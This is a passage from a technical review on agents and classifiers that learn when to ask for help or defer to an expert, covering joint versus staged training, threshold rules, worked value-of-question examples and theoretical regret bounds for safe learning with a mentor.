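# Learning when to ask for help while still learning the task

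## Two things to learn at once: the task and when to ask

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error. Most agents learn alone, but some can get help while they learn from a person, a scripted teacher or a stronger model that supplies the right move or a hint. Help usually takes resources, if only the helper's time, so the agent should not ask at every step. Engineers can write a fixed rule for when the agent asks, or they can train it to decide. A trained agent has to learn both the task and when to ask, and each affects the other. This raises the questions of whether learning when to ask slows down learning the task, and whether the idea works beyond small simulated worlds.

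### A learner with a gate

*Learning to Request Guidance in Emergent Communication* (Kolb, Lang and colleagues, 2019) describes a small agent, the learner, that moves through BabyAI, a set of grid worlds containing coloured balls, boxes and keys. At each step the learner sees a seven-by-seven patch of squares and an instruction such as "Go to the purple ball", then picks one of seven actions, including turning left and moving forward. A second network, the guide, has already learned to solve such tasks. It receives the same view and instruction and produces a two-word message from a vocabulary of three words, so there are nine possible messages. The learner controls a gate between the two networks, and receives the guide's message if it opens the gate or a row of zeros if it doesn't.

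This agent's *task policy* is the part that chooses moves in the grid. The gate is its *asking policy*, which determines at each step whether to request help, and the guide is the *helper*. Kolb and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for every request, called the *asking cost*, which was 0.3 on the easiest level and 0.05 on a harder one. The *help rate* is the share of steps on which the agent asks. On the easiest level it started at 1, because the researchers had biased the gate towards open, and fell to roughly 0.2 by the fiftieth epoch, or round of training.

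A little more vocabulary is needed to say how such an agent learns. At each step an agent observes the *state* s of its world, takes an *action* a and receives a *reward* r, which is a number. Its *policy* maps states to actions. It tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of future rewards, with each further step into the future counting for less by a factor γ. Many agents do this by estimating *values*: Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The action with the highest Q-value is the agent's best guess, and an occasional random move keeps it exploring. Sarsa, a standard algorithm, corrects the estimate after every step:

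Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α sets the size of the correction. The formula uses only what the agent actually did and what happened next, so anything that changes the agent's actions also changes what it learns.

*Imitation learning* does without rewards. The agent gets examples of states paired with correct actions, and training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how far the agent's choices are from the correct ones. Kolb and colleagues used this method. Their loss was

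L = L_ce + λg

where L_ce (the cross-entropy) is large when the policy gives the correct action a low probability, g is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is shut, and λ is the asking cost. The correct actions came from a third network, an expert on the level, and the learner received them in training whether it had asked or not. The gate controlled only the hint.

### Clouse's agent and the threshold rule

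Asking agents go back at least to Jeffery Clouse's doctoral work at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996). His "ask for help" agent had one action more than the task required. When it took that action, as Kolb and colleagues describe the set-up, a trainer chose the move in its place. The agent asked when it was "confused", which Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, explain as having about equal quality estimates for all the actions open to it. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, write the measure out:

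I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

with the maximum and minimum taken over the actions a. Clouse's agent asked whenever this gap fell below a set value. This is a *threshold rule*: a fixed rule that asks whenever a measure of uncertainty passes some level.

The rule is sensible and takes little computation, but a small gap can mean either that the agent has not yet learned which action is better or that the actions are equally good, in which case help is wasted. Torrey and Taylor used the same formula for the opposite purpose. They computed the gap from a fully trained teacher's Q-values and had the teacher give advice when it was *large*, which they took as a sign that the choice mattered. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), Amir, Kamar and colleagues defined both versions for a student, one that asks when its own gap is small and one that asks when it is large,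 and re-tested Clouse's rule in Pac-Man. They also point out that a student's Q-values are noisy, so any rule based on them will be weak early on, when the student most needs help.

Giving the learner more help does not safely solve this problem. *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (da Silva, Glatt and Costa, 2017) reports that Clouse himself concluded that too much advice may hamper the learner.

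Later threshold rules were more refined. Chernova and Veloso's agent, which learned by imitation, asked for help when its classifier had too little confidence in the chosen action or when the current state was too far from the nearest state a teacher had demonstrated. The algorithm recalculated both thresholds as demonstrations came in; the distance limit, for example, was three times the average distance between neighbouring examples. Such an agent asks for help less often as it learns, although nobody has trained it to ask less. But the rule gets no feedback on its own decisions, so if a certain kind of request never improves anything, the agent will keep making it for as long as its confidence stays low.

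An agent can learn when to ask from feedback on its requests. In the notation of *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent makes a query decision q_t of 0 or 1 at each step t, and sees the mentor's action only if q_t is 1. If each request carries a penalty c, the agent's payoff for the step is r_t − c·q_t, and it can learn by trial and error which requests help enough to outweigh the penalty. One simple way to build this is to add "ask" to the agent's ordinary actions. *Learning to Query Internet Text for Informing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) does this with text as the source of help. An agent has to ask sometimes to learn whether asking is worthwhile. In the 2022 paper, the agent had to take the query action 25% of the time at the start of training, to speed up learning.

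### Joint, alternating and staged training

Once the asking policy needs training, somebody has to decide when to train it.

In *joint training*, the task policy and the asking policy change at the same time. In Kolb and colleagues' learner, for example, one loss covers both errors and requests, and each update adjusts the gate along with everything else. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same goal for robots, with a robot policy and a query policy to optimise jointly and a penalty above zero for each query. Joint training lets the asking policy keep up with the learner, so it can ask about doors while they are hard and stop later. However, each policy has to adapt to the other while the other is still changing.

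*Alternating training* updates the task policy and the asking policy in turn over repeated rounds. The engineer trains the task policy while keeping the asking policy fixed, then does the reverse. Between rounds, the asking policy is out of date by an amount that depends on how long the rounds are.

In *staged training*, the agent learns the task first, and then the engineer freezes the task policy and trains the asking policy on top. Learning to ask cannot slow down learning the task, because the task has already been learned. The drawback is that the agent has no learned asking policy during the period when help could have taught it most. Staged training produces an agent that knows when to ask *while working*, which many applications need, but choosing the right questions *while learning* is a different ability. Success with staged training is therefore not evidence that joint training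 would have worked as well.

### Is asking an auxiliary task?

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks for the policy and the values, already has a name for a second thing learned beside the first. An *auxiliary task* usually means an extra prediction that the network makes during training. A tutorial from RBC Borealis, the research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, describes the standard construction. The last layer of the network splits into several "heads", one for the policy, one for the value and one for the extra prediction, such as how far away a wall is or how close the episode is to its end. All the heads sit on the same lower layers, and their losses add up:

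L = L_main + λ_aux · L_aux

The prediction may speed up learning of the main task because it gives the shared layers something to learn from at every step, whereas rewards may be rare. It may also slow learning if the extra loss moves the shared weights in a direction that is bad for the main task, or if its weight λ_aux is too large. One remedy in the tutorial is to compare the directions in which the two losses would move the weights and skip the auxiliary update when they conflict.

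Experiments support both possibilities. In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) simulated a classic experiment in which a rodent must find a platform hidden under cloudy water. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the platform and nothing otherwise. They trained ten agents with each of several auxiliary tasks. Most tasks in which the agent had to output a number, such as the distance to the goal, made no significant difference. Tasks in which it had to output a category, such as which wall it was facing, slowed learning at the start but led to better policies by the end of training. Early learning seemed to speed up only when the agent received a small bonus for entering parts of the maze it had not yet visited in that episode.

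The pattern is suggestive, though ten agents per condition is a modest sample, and Liu and Borisyuk deliberately used a setting in which agents without auxiliary tasks tended to fall short of the best policy, to leave room for improvement. The exploration bonus differs from the others in the list because it was a reward rather than a prediction, and it acted by changing where the agent went.

Asking for help also works in that way. A request changes what happens next, whereas a prediction about walls affects the agent's next move only through the slow change of shared weights. This is so even when asking is built much like an ordinary auxiliary task. In Kolb and colleagues' learner, for example, the gate takes the same internal representation as the task policy and adds a weighted term to the loss. In Amir and colleagues' teacher-student set-up, the student carries out the suggested action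 and updates its Q-values as if it had chosen that action itself. The teacher has then supplied the action a in the Sarsa formula above, and through it the reward and the next state. Torrey and Taylor liken advice to "a particularly lucky form of exploration".

Their Pac-Man results show how much the timing of advice matters. The teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and the student trained for a thousand games. In one pairing of teacher and student, a teacher that gave all its advice at the start was not significantly better than no teacher. Giving the same amount of advice only in important states did help, and giving it only when the student made mistakes in those states helped more. For each teacher they tried ten thresholds and reported the best, so these figures are favourable. The teacher chose the moments in that experiment,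 but timing also matters when the student chooses them, so a poor asking policy can hold back the task policy even if the two share no weights.

The effect appears even in Kolb and colleagues' learner, which received the expert's correct actions regardless. While the gate was always open, the learner's accuracy with messages rose steeply, but its accuracy when they forced the gate shut hardly changed, because it had never practiced without messages.

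### Four meanings of "slower"

That last result also shows why a claim that asking slows learning needs a definition. Four are in use or ought to be.

The simplest measure is the number of steps an agent needs to reach a given score, but it depends heavily on the score chosen. In the water maze, the category-predicting agents would look slow if that score were low and might look fast if it were high.

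The area under the learning curve avoids that choice. A learning curve plots performance against the amount of training, and the area beneath it covers the whole run, so an early delay lowers an agent's score even if the agent later catches up. Torrey and Taylor compared teachers by this measure, averaging each curve over at least thirty students. However, curves with different shapes can have the same area, such as one with a slow start and a strong finish and one with a fast start and a weak finish.

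Both measures give misleading results if the agent keeps its helper during the test, because they then partly measure how good the helper is. *Unaided performance* is how well the agent does the task when help is withdrawn. To measure this, Torrey and Taylor paused training every few games to run evaluation games with no teaching, and Kolb and colleagues forced the gate shut. In many of Kolb and colleagues' runs, the trained learner did slightly better with the gate shut, perhaps because it had grown used to working without messages and the occasional one disrupted it.

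The last measure is total training, including training the asking policy. It matters most for staged training. Suppose, in an invented example, that an agent masters a task in a million steps and its asking policy then takes another 400,000. The first three measures would show no drawback to asking, even though it made training 40% longer.

Da Silva, Glatt and Costa had a related worry about another group's system, in which the *teacher* had to learn when to give advice. They doubted whether its advantages made up for its poor performance in the first steps of learning. The answer depends on the measure used, since the area under the curve includes those first steps and a final score does not.

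### Separating the second task from the loss of help

Even with an agreed measure, a slower curve does not show that learning to ask was the cause. Kolb and colleagues compared their learner with one that had no guide and one that received a message at every step. Their learner started faster than the unguided one and kept up with the guided one. Between epochs 10 and 30, its success rate dipped while the others' did not, then recovered to match them. The dip came just as the gate was closing, and Kolb and colleagues attribute it to the task policy adjusting to the loss of familiar messages. That is plausible, but the gate was learning during the same epochs, and interference between the two learning processes would produce a dip in the same place. The comparison agents can't show which explanation is right, because neither had help and then lost it.

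The experiment needs a *matched-rate control*, a comparison agent that gets the same amount of help on a schedule it did not have to learn. One would record the learned gate's help rate in each epoch, then train a new learner whose gate opens at random at those rates. If the new learner dips just as far, the withdrawal of help explains the dip, but if it doesn't dip, the likely cause is having to learn when to ask. Matching only the total amount of help would not be enough, as Torrey and Taylor showed with a teacher that used up its advice early.

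Learning when to ask may slow an agent down, while asking at good moments may speed it up, and a comparison with randomly timed help shows only the net effect. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found in a gridworld and in the video game Pong that an agent that asked when uncertain did better than one advised at random states, so the choice of moments can matter a good deal. If a learned asking policy only ties with random help at the same rate, good timing could therefore be offsetting a slowdown from learning to ask. A stricter control would use a threshold rule and adjust the threshold during training to match the learned policy's help rate. The comparison agent would then also choose its moments with some sense, but would have only the task to learn.

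## Theory: when a question is worth its cost, and why that changes during learning

Theorists usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Vandenhof, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, adds an action that lets the agent query a teacher in any state at a fixed cost.

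Even without a teacher, an agent has to choose between exploiting the action that looks best and exploring one it knows less about. Asking a teacher is a third option. A query brings advice at once but carries a known penalty. Exploring has no such penalty, but it may take many tries and some bad moves. The value of asking therefore depends partly on how much the agent would have learned on its own.

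Vandenhof's algorithm, VOE/Q, decides whether to ask using the *value of information*, a classical idea from decision theory. The value of a piece of information is how much it is expected to improve later decisions, so it is zero if the information would change none of them. VOE/Q applies this idea to the Q-values of a neural network and chooses between the ordinary actions and the query in one step. Vandenhof tested it on a maze and on Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. It beat the baselines when a teacher was available, and earned more cumulative reward than reinforcement learning alone.

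It also did substantially better than many other exploration methods when there was no teacher, so some of its advantage with a teacher may have come from better exploration rather than from well-chosen questions. The agent also earned its cumulative reward with the teacher available, so that reward doesn't measure how well it performs unaided.

### One question, worked through

Suppose a learner picks the correct action in some situation with probability 0.85. A correct action earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Asking always yields the correct action but subtracts 0.2 from the reward. The learner earns 0.85 on average by acting alone and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 by asking, so asking lowers the average reward by 0.05.

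Now suppose that the answer also teaches the learner something, so that it is right with probability 0.95 on ten later visits, when it acts unaided. Assume that it would have gained nothing from its own attempts. The ten visits then earn 9.5 instead of 8.5, and the question gains 0.95 overall. In general, the net value of a question is

V = (1 − p) − c + n(p′ − p)

where p is the learner's accuracy before the answer, p′ its accuracy afterwards, c the asking cost and n the number of later visits. The first two terms are the effect now and the last is the effect later. Here are some other invented cases, all with a cost of 0.2:

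| Situation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Later visits | Effect now | Effect later | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.50 | 0.60 | 10 | +0.30 | +1.00 | +1.30 |
| The example above | 0.85 | 0.95 | 10 | −0.05 | +1.00 | +0.95 |
| Nearly learned | 0.95 | 0.96 | 10 | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Last visit | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The learner could be on the same square with the same instruction in all four rows, yet it should ask in only two of them. The right decision depends on how much is still to be learned and how often the learner will use it. An asking policy that receives only the state of the task can't represent this, so it has to learn one answer and later replace it. This takes time. If the agent estimates the value of asking with Sarsa-style corrections and a step size of 0.1, about 35% of the estimate still dates from before the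 last ten corrections.

Assigning credit for a question is also difficult. Agents often train in episodes, each a separate run of the task, and the return for one episode excludes rewards from later ones. If the ten later visits fall in later episodes, the return for the episode in which the agent asks includes only the loss of 0.05. An asking policy trained on that return would learn not to ask and would miss a net gain of 0.95. Discounting can have nearly the same effect within a long episode. With γ = 0.99 and a hundred steps between visits, the later gain shrinks from 1 to about 0.06, which is barely more than the loss from asking.

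In principle, the value of a question in a given state can stay fixed during learning if the state includes what the agent has learned so far. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, applied this idea to a related problem, in which the agent sees its reward only if it accepts a penalty. (It requests feedback after acting, whereas Vandenhof's agent requests advice.) They related the problem to a *Bayes-adaptive* MDP, whose states include the agent's beliefs about its environment. Each combination of situation and beliefs then has a fixed value for requesting feedback, which the agent can use to plan. Their algorithm simulates possible futures and approaches the best possible behaviour as computation grows.

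In practice, it was near-optimal on small problems. On larger ones it beat a Q-learner equipped with special heuristics, which is a weaker result. Krueger, Leike and colleagues (2020) explain in *Active Reinforcement Learning* that the long-term value of paying for a reward is intractable to compute exactly, even in a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs. Researchers therefore have to use heuristics.

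One shortcut is to value each question as if no others would follow. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues did this in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, modelling how a human operator's possible answers could improve the agent's behaviour. Another is to ask when uncertainty passes a threshold, and to adjust the threshold during training. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* does this with uncertainty in the agent's Q-values, and the agent asks for a demonstration when that uncertainty is high. Both methods calculate when to ask as the learner progresses, so neither has to train an asking policy.

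### Four ways the second task could slow the first

*Conflicting gradients.* Training lowers a loss by moving the network's weights against the *gradient*, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the task policy and the asking policy share weights, two gradients act on them. Write g_task for the gradient of the task loss, g_ask for that of the asking loss and λ for the weight on the latter. A small step of size η then lowers the task loss by about

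η ( ‖g_task‖² + λ g_task · g_ask )

The second term is negative when the angle between the two gradients is more than 90 degrees. If the weighted asking gradient is half as long as the task gradient and the angle between them is 120 degrees, each step makes 25% less progress on the task. Kolb and colleagues' learner could have this problem because its gate and its task policy read the same representation. The gate is also either open or shut, so it has no useful gradient, and the researchers had to train it with an approximate one.

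To test whether the conflict between the gradients slows the learner, one can stop the asking gradient from reaching the shared layers and check whether unaided performance then rises faster at the same help rate. Recording the angle between the gradients during training is a weaker test. It would show whether they conflict, but opposing steps may cancel out later, so the conflict may not matter.

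An asking policy that lags behind the learner will ask about things the learner has already mastered and leave out questions it now needs to ask. To measure the effect of this lag, a researcher could save the agent at intervals, freeze its task policy and train a new asking policy on it until the new one stops improving. The difference in reward between the new and old asking policies, after subtracting the penalties for asking, is the reward lost because the old policy is out of date. To test whether the lag also slows learning of the task, the researcher could continue training two copies of the saved learner, one with each asking policy, and later compare how well they perform without help. This takes a lot of computation, but there is no obvious way to distinguish a poor asking policy from an outdated one with less.

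*Lost practice.* When the helper acts in the learner's place, as in Clouse's set-up, the learner doesn't find out what its own choice would have led to. In the worked example, the learner was assumed to learn nothing from its own attempts. Suppose instead that one attempt would have raised its accuracy from 0.85 to 0.92. Asking then improves accuracy on each later visit by only 0.03 more than the attempt would have, and the question's net value falls from 0.95 to 0.25. If the attempt would have taught the learner as much as the answer, the question's net value is -0.05.

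The measurement again starts with two copies of one saved learner in the same states. One copy acts alone, the other receives help, and both then take an unaided test in those states. Either copy could do better on the test. In a long maze with a reward only at the exit, for example, the learner may learn very little from most unaided attempts, so help would replace little useful practice.

*Dependence on help.* A task policy that trains with the helper's messages as an input may come to rely on them, as happened in Kolb and colleagues' runs while the gate was always open. Unlike lost practice, this can occur in states the learner has visited thousands of times. It shows up as a widening gap between performance with and without help. Another useful test is to withdraw help permanently at several points in training and count the steps until the learner recovers. Quick recovery suggests that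 the learner had the skill but had grown used to the messages, while slow recovery suggests that it never acquired the skill.

Getting help can cause lost practice and dependence under any rule for when to ask, including a threshold rule or a random schedule. Conflicting gradients and the moving target arise only when the learner also has to learn when to ask. Comparing a learned asking policy with a matched-rate control, which asks equally often, therefore removes most of the effect of lost practice and dependence. The remaining difference reflects conflicting gradients, the moving target, and any benefit from good timing.

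### What theorists can guarantee

Several theorists have proved that an agent can learn to do well while asking for help less and less often. Their results bound the *regret*, which is how much less reward the agent earns than a reference policy over the whole run, including the time it spends learning.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studied *traps*, states from which the agent can never recover. Her example has two environments. In the first, one action earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out safely, and no algorithm does well in both. Most earlier guarantees relied on the assumption that there were no traps or that the agent could start again.

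Kosoy's agent can delegate a move to an advisor. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each covering both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a stretch of time. Before each move, it checks whether any other hypothesis it has not yet discarded implies that the advisor would never make that move. If one does, the move might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates.

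The number of delegations stays low because each one is informative. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must take a best long-term action with at least some small probability ε. Under the hypothesis the agent is following, the advisor therefore makes the proposed move with probability at least ε, while under at least one other hypothesis it never does. If the advisor makes the move, the agent can discard any hypothesis under which it never would. If the advisor repeatedly doesn't, the hypothesis the agent is following becomes less credible.

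The horizon H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count in the agent's return. Kosoy's bound on regret grows as H^(3/4), and the bound on the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). If the horizon becomes sixteen times longer, the bound on delegations about doubles and the bound on total regret grows eightfold, so the bound on average regret per step halves. Questions therefore become very rare over long horizons. But the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses must all be finite, and both bounds grow at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so doubling the number of hypotheses multiplies them by at least 2.8. The designer also has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon in advance.

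An agent in a realistic setting may never see the same state twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows for infinitely many inputs. In its model, the agent's payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent aims to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from a mentor's answers.

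Their first result is negative. In the worst case, any algorithm that asks a *sublinear* number of questions is nearly certain to cause catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Sublinear means that the share of steps with a question goes to zero as the run gets longer. To prove the result, they divide the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about another. The number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps. The agent therefore never asks a question in most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but there are enough wrong guesses to make catastrophe nearly certain.

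For the positive result they add one assumption, that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is fatal. They also rely on *local generalization*, which they assume in the negative result too, where it limits the risk from each wrong guess. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a, then for some constant L

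| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

Using the mentor's answer from a similar situation adds only a little risk, and the closer the match, the smaller the risk. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then finds the nearest input for which the mentor recommended that action, and asks the mentor for help if the distance is above a set limit. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Together they bring the agent's total regret to zero as the run gets longer, so it becomes about as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues published the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

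Avoiding catastrophe isn't the same as doing a task well, since an agent could be safe and useless. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2026, Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell extended the guarantee to reward in MDPs with irreversible actions. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then goes its own way, so an agent that falls into a trap is charged for everything it misses afterwards. Over T steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

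T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Both are sublinear, but only just when n is large. Leaving out constants and the other factors in the bound, a run of a million steps gives about 32,000 questions for n = 1, about 530,000 for n = 10 and about 930,000 for n = 100. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, and although a good encoding would have far fewer, the bound promises little independence on any run of practical length. The exponent comes from having to cover the whole space with questions, and the authors suggest that giving the agent data in advance could reduce the number considerably.

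They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. The agent must also observe the full state, and part of the algorithm takes a lot of computation. Unlike Kosoy's result, theirs covers infinite state spaces, but it guarantees only that the agent nearly matches its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can end up better than its advisor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) has since studied the case where there is no mentor and the cautious option is to abstain.

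All of these asking rules are derived mathematically. Kosoy bases hers on the agent's beliefs, and Plaut and his co-authors calculate a distance limit from the length of the run and the number of dimensions. The agent asks less as its collected answers make more situations familiar, but no training process adjusts the rule. The rule takes the learner's current knowledge as an input, so it still works as that knowledge changes. Asking and doing the task share no weights, so their gradients can't conflict. The 2026 agent doesn't learn from its own actions, so asking for help doesn't deprive it of useful practice.

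The guarantees show that an agent can eventually almost stop asking without losing much reward, but they don't establish whether a *learned* asking policy would achieve this, or how much it would slow the task. For classifiers, which handle each case separately, theorists have bounded how many examples are needed to learn a rule for deferring to an expert. A comparable result is harder to get for agents, because an agent's question also affects which states it meets next.

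The 2026 algorithm also asks questions in familiar situations, at random and at a low rate, and uses the answers to improve its default behaviour. The proof relies on this randomness because it makes those answers a fair sample of everything the agent meets. A policy that learned to ask only when in difficulty would avoid these extra questions, but the learner would then get no correction on mistakes it makes with confidence.

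### When the estimate of success is wrong

Confident mistakes are the subject of an August 2026 preprint, which has not been through peer review. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers a small language model that can hand a problem over to a larger one partway through its answer. At each step the system estimates the probability that the small model will succeed, and hands over if the estimate is below a threshold. At the last step, the threshold is

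q − c/L

where q is the larger model's probability of being right, c the cost of handing over and L the cost of a wrong answer. With the numbers from the worked example (q = 1, c = 0.2 and L = 1) the threshold is 0.8. The learner's accuracy was 0.85, so the formula agrees that asking doesn't pay if only the present answer counts. Earlier in the answer, the simplest version of the rule adds a term for the computation that the small model would still have to do.

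Shaikh's main result concerns *calibration*, the match between estimated and actual chances of success. Let B be the true probability of success given the evidence so far, and B̂ the system's estimate of it. The excess cost of deciding with the estimate is at most

L · E|B − B̂|

that is, the cost of an error times the average size of the misestimate. This holds at the threshold where asking and continuing cost the same. An earlier draft claimed it for any threshold, and Shaikh retracted that with a counterexample in which the excess cost was 0.26 and the supposed limit 0.02. At other thresholds the bound has an extra term.

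Under this bound, a small model does the most damage when it fails while its estimate is high. Shaikh simulated this by giving some failing cases the same signals as successes. When the share of such cases rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The system also handed over fewer cases, 37% instead of 47%, because these failing cases looked safe. The simulation was built to fit the theory's assumptions, so it illustrates the bound but doesn't test it. In a first trial with two real coding models, two of Shaikh's three preregistered predictions held.

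The rule is partly learned. The system fits its estimate of success to labelled examples, then derives the threshold from the costs. Shaikh advises against training the whole decision end to end because the system would then need retraining whenever the costs changed, and people could no longer monitor the estimate. These are practical objections, not evidence that such training would fail.

Shaikh's small model stays fixed, which makes the method hard to apply to an agent that is still learning. The error from fitting the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs, all from the same model. If the agent improves in the meantime, an estimate fitted to its old runs will be too low and lead to unnecessary questions. The threshold also leaves out what the agent could learn from an answer, so applying it to the worked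 example would mean not asking a question with a net value of 0.95.

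## Classifiers that learn to defer: joint and staged training compared

A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as X-rays that show pneumonia and X-rays that don't. In *learning to defer*, a second function sends some cases to an expert instead. The system still has to learn both the task and when to ask, but its decision on one case doesn't affect which case comes next. This makes joint and staged training easier to compare for classifiers than for agents.

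The classifier h gives each input x a label, so it corresponds to the task policy. The *rejector* r corresponds to the asking policy: the classifier decides if r(x) = 0, and the expert decides if r(x) = 1. The training data contain the true label y and the expert's answer m for each case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the joint loss as

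L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here E is the average over cases, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The loss counts the errors of whichever of the two decided each case. If deferring has a penalty c, the second term also includes c for each deferred case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) still starts from this loss. Some papers, including *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), call joint training "single-stage" and staged training "two-stage".

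### Why the most accurate classifier may be the wrong one

If h and r could be any functions, the two tasks wouldn't conflict. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best h would choose the most probable label for every input, as an ordinary classifier should, and the best r would defer whenever the expert was at least as likely as h to be right. But a real classifier has limited capacity, and it may do better to use that capacity on cases the expert finds hard.

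Suppose, in an invented example, that 60% of cases belong to group A, where the expert is always right, and 40% to group B, where the expert can only guess. Two simple classifiers are available:

| Classifier | Accuracy on group A | Accuracy on group B | Accuracy alone | System accuracy if group A goes to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 60% | 72% | 84% |
| Second | 50% | 95% | 68% | 98% |

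Staged training picks the first classifier because it is more accurate on its own, and the system reaches 84% accuracy. Joint training can pick the second classifier and reach 98%.

Mozannar and Sontag ran a similar test with linear classifiers and rejectors on artificial data. In each of 200 trials they generated two groups of cases, with an expert who followed the best possible rule for one of them. Joint training beat staged training by 6.4 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 9.1. It did about as well as a system that was given the group of each training case. This advantage appeared only when the loss gave no weight to the classifier's accuracy on cases the expert labelled correctly. When the loss counted those cases, joint training only matched staged training, because it still fitted the classifier to both groups.

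### How much data the second function takes

Mozannar and Sontag also bounded the error of a jointly trained pair. Let ĥ and r̂ be the pair with the lowest joint loss on n training cases, and let h* and r* be the best pair available in the classes of functions H and R. Write ρ for the expert's error rate. For tasks with two labels, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(ĥ, r̂) ≤ L(h*, r*) + ℜₙ(H) + ℜₙ(R) + ℜ_{nρ/2}(R) + 2√( log(2/δ) / 2n ) + (ρ/2) · exp(−nρ/8)

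ℜₙ(H) is the *Rademacher complexity* of H, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels on n cases. A class with high complexity needs more data before good training results reliably indicate good results on new cases. The bound therefore adds one complexity term for the classifier and two for the rejector. The last two terms in the bound allow for unlucky samples and shrink as n grows.

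The second complexity term for the rejector is larger when the expert is more accurate, because the rejector has fewer expert mistakes to learn from. If the expert errs on 10% of 2,000 cases, nρ/2 is only 100. Complexity usually falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of cases, so this term would be about 4.5 times as large as ℜₙ(R).

A bound for a classifier trained alone would have no term for a rejector, so learning both functions may need more data. The bound for learning both is only an upper limit, so it doesn't establish that more data will be needed.

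To avoid the extra cost, Mozannar and Sontag put both functions in one network. It has an output for each label and one more for deferring, and it takes the option with the highest score. Counting errors gives no useful gradient, so they train the network with a smoother loss:

L_CE = −log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_⊥

Here p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and p_⊥ is the probability it gives to deferring. The first term rewards the correct label in every case, and the second rewards deferring when the expert was right. The loss is *consistent*, which means minimising it over all possible functions leads to the same decisions as minimising the joint loss.

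Mozannar and Sontag tested joint training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a simulated expert who knew five classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the joint system reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for a staged system with two networks. With the full 50,000 images, the joint system led by about one percentage point on average across experts of different strengths. They attribute the large gain on little data to training one network instead of two. That may be only part of the reason, since they got identical results when they used separate networks for the labels and the deferral score but kept the joint loss.

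Finding the best pair can also take far more computation than finding a good classifier. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved that even when some linear classifier and rejector together make no errors, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists doubt. Without a rejector, standard methods quickly find a perfect linear classifier if one exists. The result is for the worst case, and on artificial data where a perfect linear pair exists, their own loss reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for staged training and 89.1% for L_CE.

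### Joint against staged training

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) compares joint and staged training. In its staged training, the classifier learns to make as few errors as possible on all cases, including those that later go to the expert.

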